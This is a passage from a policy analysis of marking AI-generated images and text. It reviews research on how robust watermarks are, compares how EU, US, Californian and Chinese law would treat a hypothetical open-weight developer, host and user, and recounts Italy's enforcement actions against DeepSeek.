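Researchers have tried to build the mark into the model, so that it appears whatever software runs the weights. Fernandez and colleagues retrained the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels, so that every picture carried a hidden signature. Their detector still detected the signature in more than 90 percent of pictures cropped to a tenth of their content, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that training the same model a little further removed the signature without spoiling the pictures.

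Text models have the same weakness. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained a model on watermarked output until it produced the watermark by itself. Further training on ordinary text removed the watermark.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) had a more encouraging result in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. They made small random changes to a model's parameters that a detector could recognise from the model's text alone. When they tried to remove the mark by adding noise to the parameters, the model's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100 by the time detection fell to 50 percent. However, their proof that nobody can remove the mark depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows.

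*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that existing watermarks do not reliably survive ordinary changes to open models, such as fine-tuning them on new data, merging them with other models, or storing their parameters at lower precision to fit a smaller computer. A company that retrains a model to write in its house style could therefore erase the watermark by accident.

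In December 2025, the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice suggested that open-weight developers encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the final Code is less prescriptive than the first draft in some respects. In its guidelines, the European Commission only encourages open-weight developers to mark at the model level, where proportionate and feasible.

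The research supports that caution, but a fragile mark would still be useful. An authority could use it to catch the Texas firm if the firm ran the model unchanged, as many hosts do. The authority would also need a way to detect the mark, which the Hangzhou company might not share.

Model developers can sign the Code even though the legal duty falls only on system providers. By 18 November, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories for the section on providers. They include Black Forest Labs, Meta and Mistral, which have all published open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three leading Chinese developers of open models, are not on the list.

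### The same picture under four laws

| Law | Company in Hangzhou | Firm in Texas | Woman in Bologna | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No marking duty for bare weights | Must mark and provide a detector | No duty if her use is purely personal | Fines on the firm |
| US federal | No marking duty | No marking duty, but must keep any promise to mark | None | FTC order against the firm |
| California | Possibly a covered provider | Probably a covered provider | None | Lawsuit against the firm |
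| China | Must label its services in China | None, unless it serves people in China | None | Blocking foreign services |

#### The EU

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50, so an open-source image generator must mark its output like any other. The Hangzhou company is not covered by this duty because the European Commission regards bare weights as a component rather than an AI system. If the company published a ready-to-run program with the weights, it would become a provider and would have to build in a mark, although users could still delete that part of the code.

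The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models add little to Italy's enforcement options. The European Commission counts a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Foreign developers of such models normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, open-source exemptions apply only if the developer does not monetise the model and makes its architecture and parameters public. The Hangzhou company can therefore publish its model without appointing an EU representative.

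The Texas firm is a provider because it offers an image generator to people in the EU under its own name. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider may rely on marks built in by the model's developer but remains responsible for compliance. The Hangzhou company built in none, so the Texas firm has to add them itself, which it can do because it runs the software. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) warns of supply chains in which every company assumes that another is handling the marks. The Texas firm would have a better defence if it sold only a programming interface to the model, because it could argue that it offers a model and not a system.

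The Act also covers foreign providers that never enter the EU market if people use their output in the EU. Because images cross borders easily, a literal reading could cover nearly every image generator in the world. The European Commission therefore says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use does not by itself bring a provider under the Act. Faegre Drinker lists this among the changes that matter commercially to American organisations.

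If a Texas firm blocked European visitors and a woman in Europe bypassed the block to generate a picture, the firm would probably have no duty under the labelling rules. Authorities could still treat the picture itself as non-compliant.

The Commission is stricter with foreign companies that publish deepfakes. It considers that a company posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet foresees its use in the EU. On that reading, an advertising agency in São Paulo that puts an unlabelled deepfake on its public website could be breaking EU law, even if it has no European clients. Few authorities are likely to pursue such a case.

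The woman in Bologna has no obligations under the AI Act if she posts for purely personal reasons. If she regularly earns money from her posts, she is a deployer and must label the picture. National criminal law can also apply to private individuals. Since October 2025, it has been a crime in Italy to harm someone by spreading a deceptive AI fake of them without their consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. France has a similar offence, which DLA Piper says does not apply if the AI origin is evident or disclosed. Neither law covers a picture of a flooded street with nobody recognisable in it.

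If a Texas firm built its website on a Hangzhou company's model, Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency would handle the case against the firm, because another company developed the model. If the Hangzhou company ran the website itself, the AI Office would handle the case instead. Either authority could impose a fine, but American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so an American firm with no assets in Europe might not pay.

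The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance also lets an authority restrict access to a website, but only to address a serious risk that it cannot remove in any other way. A missing watermark would rarely qualify. The authority might do better to approach the app stores and payment companies the firm uses, since they have European businesses of their own to protect.

#### US federal law

No US federal law requires any of the three to mark the picture. The FTC could act if the Texas firm had falsely advertised that its pictures carried marks. Since 2006 its authority over deceptive practices has explicitly covered foreign commerce that involves significant conduct in the United States, so it could act even if all the deceived customers were Italian.

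The federal government's strongest power over the Chinese model is the Commerce Department's authority to ban transactions in technology from countries it considers foreign adversaries. In June 2024 the department used it to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. A similar order could stop the Texas firm from using the Hangzhou model. The order would need a national security reason, and it would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

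#### California

The Texas firm faces a greater risk of enforcement in California. Its website is open to Californians, so it probably counts as a provider under the state's AI Transparency Act. The Attorney General could seek $5,000 for each day its output goes unmarked, and a US court can enforce the penalty because the firm is American.

The Hangzhou company may also be a provider because it created the model, unless a court decides that weights alone are not a system. A Californian court would also need some connection between the company and the state, and offering a file that anyone can download may not be enough. Even if the state won, Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. The Act's licence rule does not help either, because it covers licensees that disable a mark, and this model never had one.

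From January 2027, download sites may not knowingly offer systems that do not place the required marks, which lets the state put pressure on those sites. Suppose the Hangzhou weights are on Hugging Face, a large American site for sharing open models. Weights place no marks unless somebody has trained them to, so on a strict reading Hugging Face would have to remove most open image generators. It could reply that bare weights are not a system, or that it cannot know what every file on the site does. The second defence would be hard to maintain for a particular model once the Attorney General had written to the site about it.

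#### China

China's labelling rules apply to services offered to the public in China. If the Hangzhou company offers its generator as an app there, it must label the output, but it has no such duty when it publishes weights for people abroad. The internet regulator, the CAC, has plenty of influence over the company, but an unlabelled picture on an Italian's Instagram account breaks no Chinese rule.

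China can act most directly against foreign providers. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, when a service from abroad reaches people in China and breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) must have the responsible bodies take technical measures against it. China already filters its internet traffic, so it can block a website without the company's cooperation.

### What Italy achieved against DeepSeek

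In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored that data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

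These measures made DeepSeek harder to get, but people who had already installed the app could keep it, and many could still open the website. The order also did not affect DeepSeek's open weights, which American companies were running on their own servers.

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company committed to clearer warnings, a remedy similar to a label. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and restored them in April after changing its practices.

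DeepSeek cooperated when it wanted to keep offering its service in Italy. The same pressure would work much less well against the Hangzhou developer that only publishes weights, because it has no local service to lose. The Texas firm is more like DeepSeek, because it wants paying customers. Both Italian cases relied on older laws, and nobody appears to have used Article 50 against a foreign provider yet.

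### Is it enough to bind the large companies?

Supporters of rules for large domestic providers argue that the rules cover most AI output, even if they miss open models, because most people use those companies' services. This argument is sound but incomplete. Most users never change the default settings, and many who prefer an open model use it through a hosted website, whose operator can also be regulated.

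A labelling rule can cover most AI output and still miss most deceptive output. Suppose large companies' tools make 900 of every 1,000 AI pictures, and 5 percent of those are meant to deceive. Of the 100 pictures from other tools, half are meant to deceive. A rule for the large companies then marks 90 percent of all AI pictures but only 45 of the 95 deceptive ones, or 47 percent. If the people behind 15 of those 45 switch to an unmarked tool, the share falls to 32 percent. These numbers are invented, and any estimate of the rule's effect needs real figures for both groups of tools.

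Open models also make it easier to remove other companies' marks. Someone can ask Claude for an essay, then rewrite it using a model on their laptop that doesn't mark its output. Delbianco and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and others that no watermark can withstand every attacker who can make small changes to a text and check that its quality has not suffered. A good open model can be used both to make the changes and to check the quality.

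Companies that mark their output may lose customers to those that don't. Fábrega and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI reportedly left watermarks out of ChatGPT partly because they might reduce its use. Companies bound by a marking rule no longer have that worry about each other, but they could still lose customers to a foreign website that ignores the rule. Large providers therefore have a commercial reason to want authorities to pursue the Texas firm as well.

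A rule for the large companies is still worth having because it costs them little and marks a lot of careless or innocent material that would otherwise confuse people. Lawmakers could extend it to commercial hosts of open models without trying to regulate everyone who downloads one.
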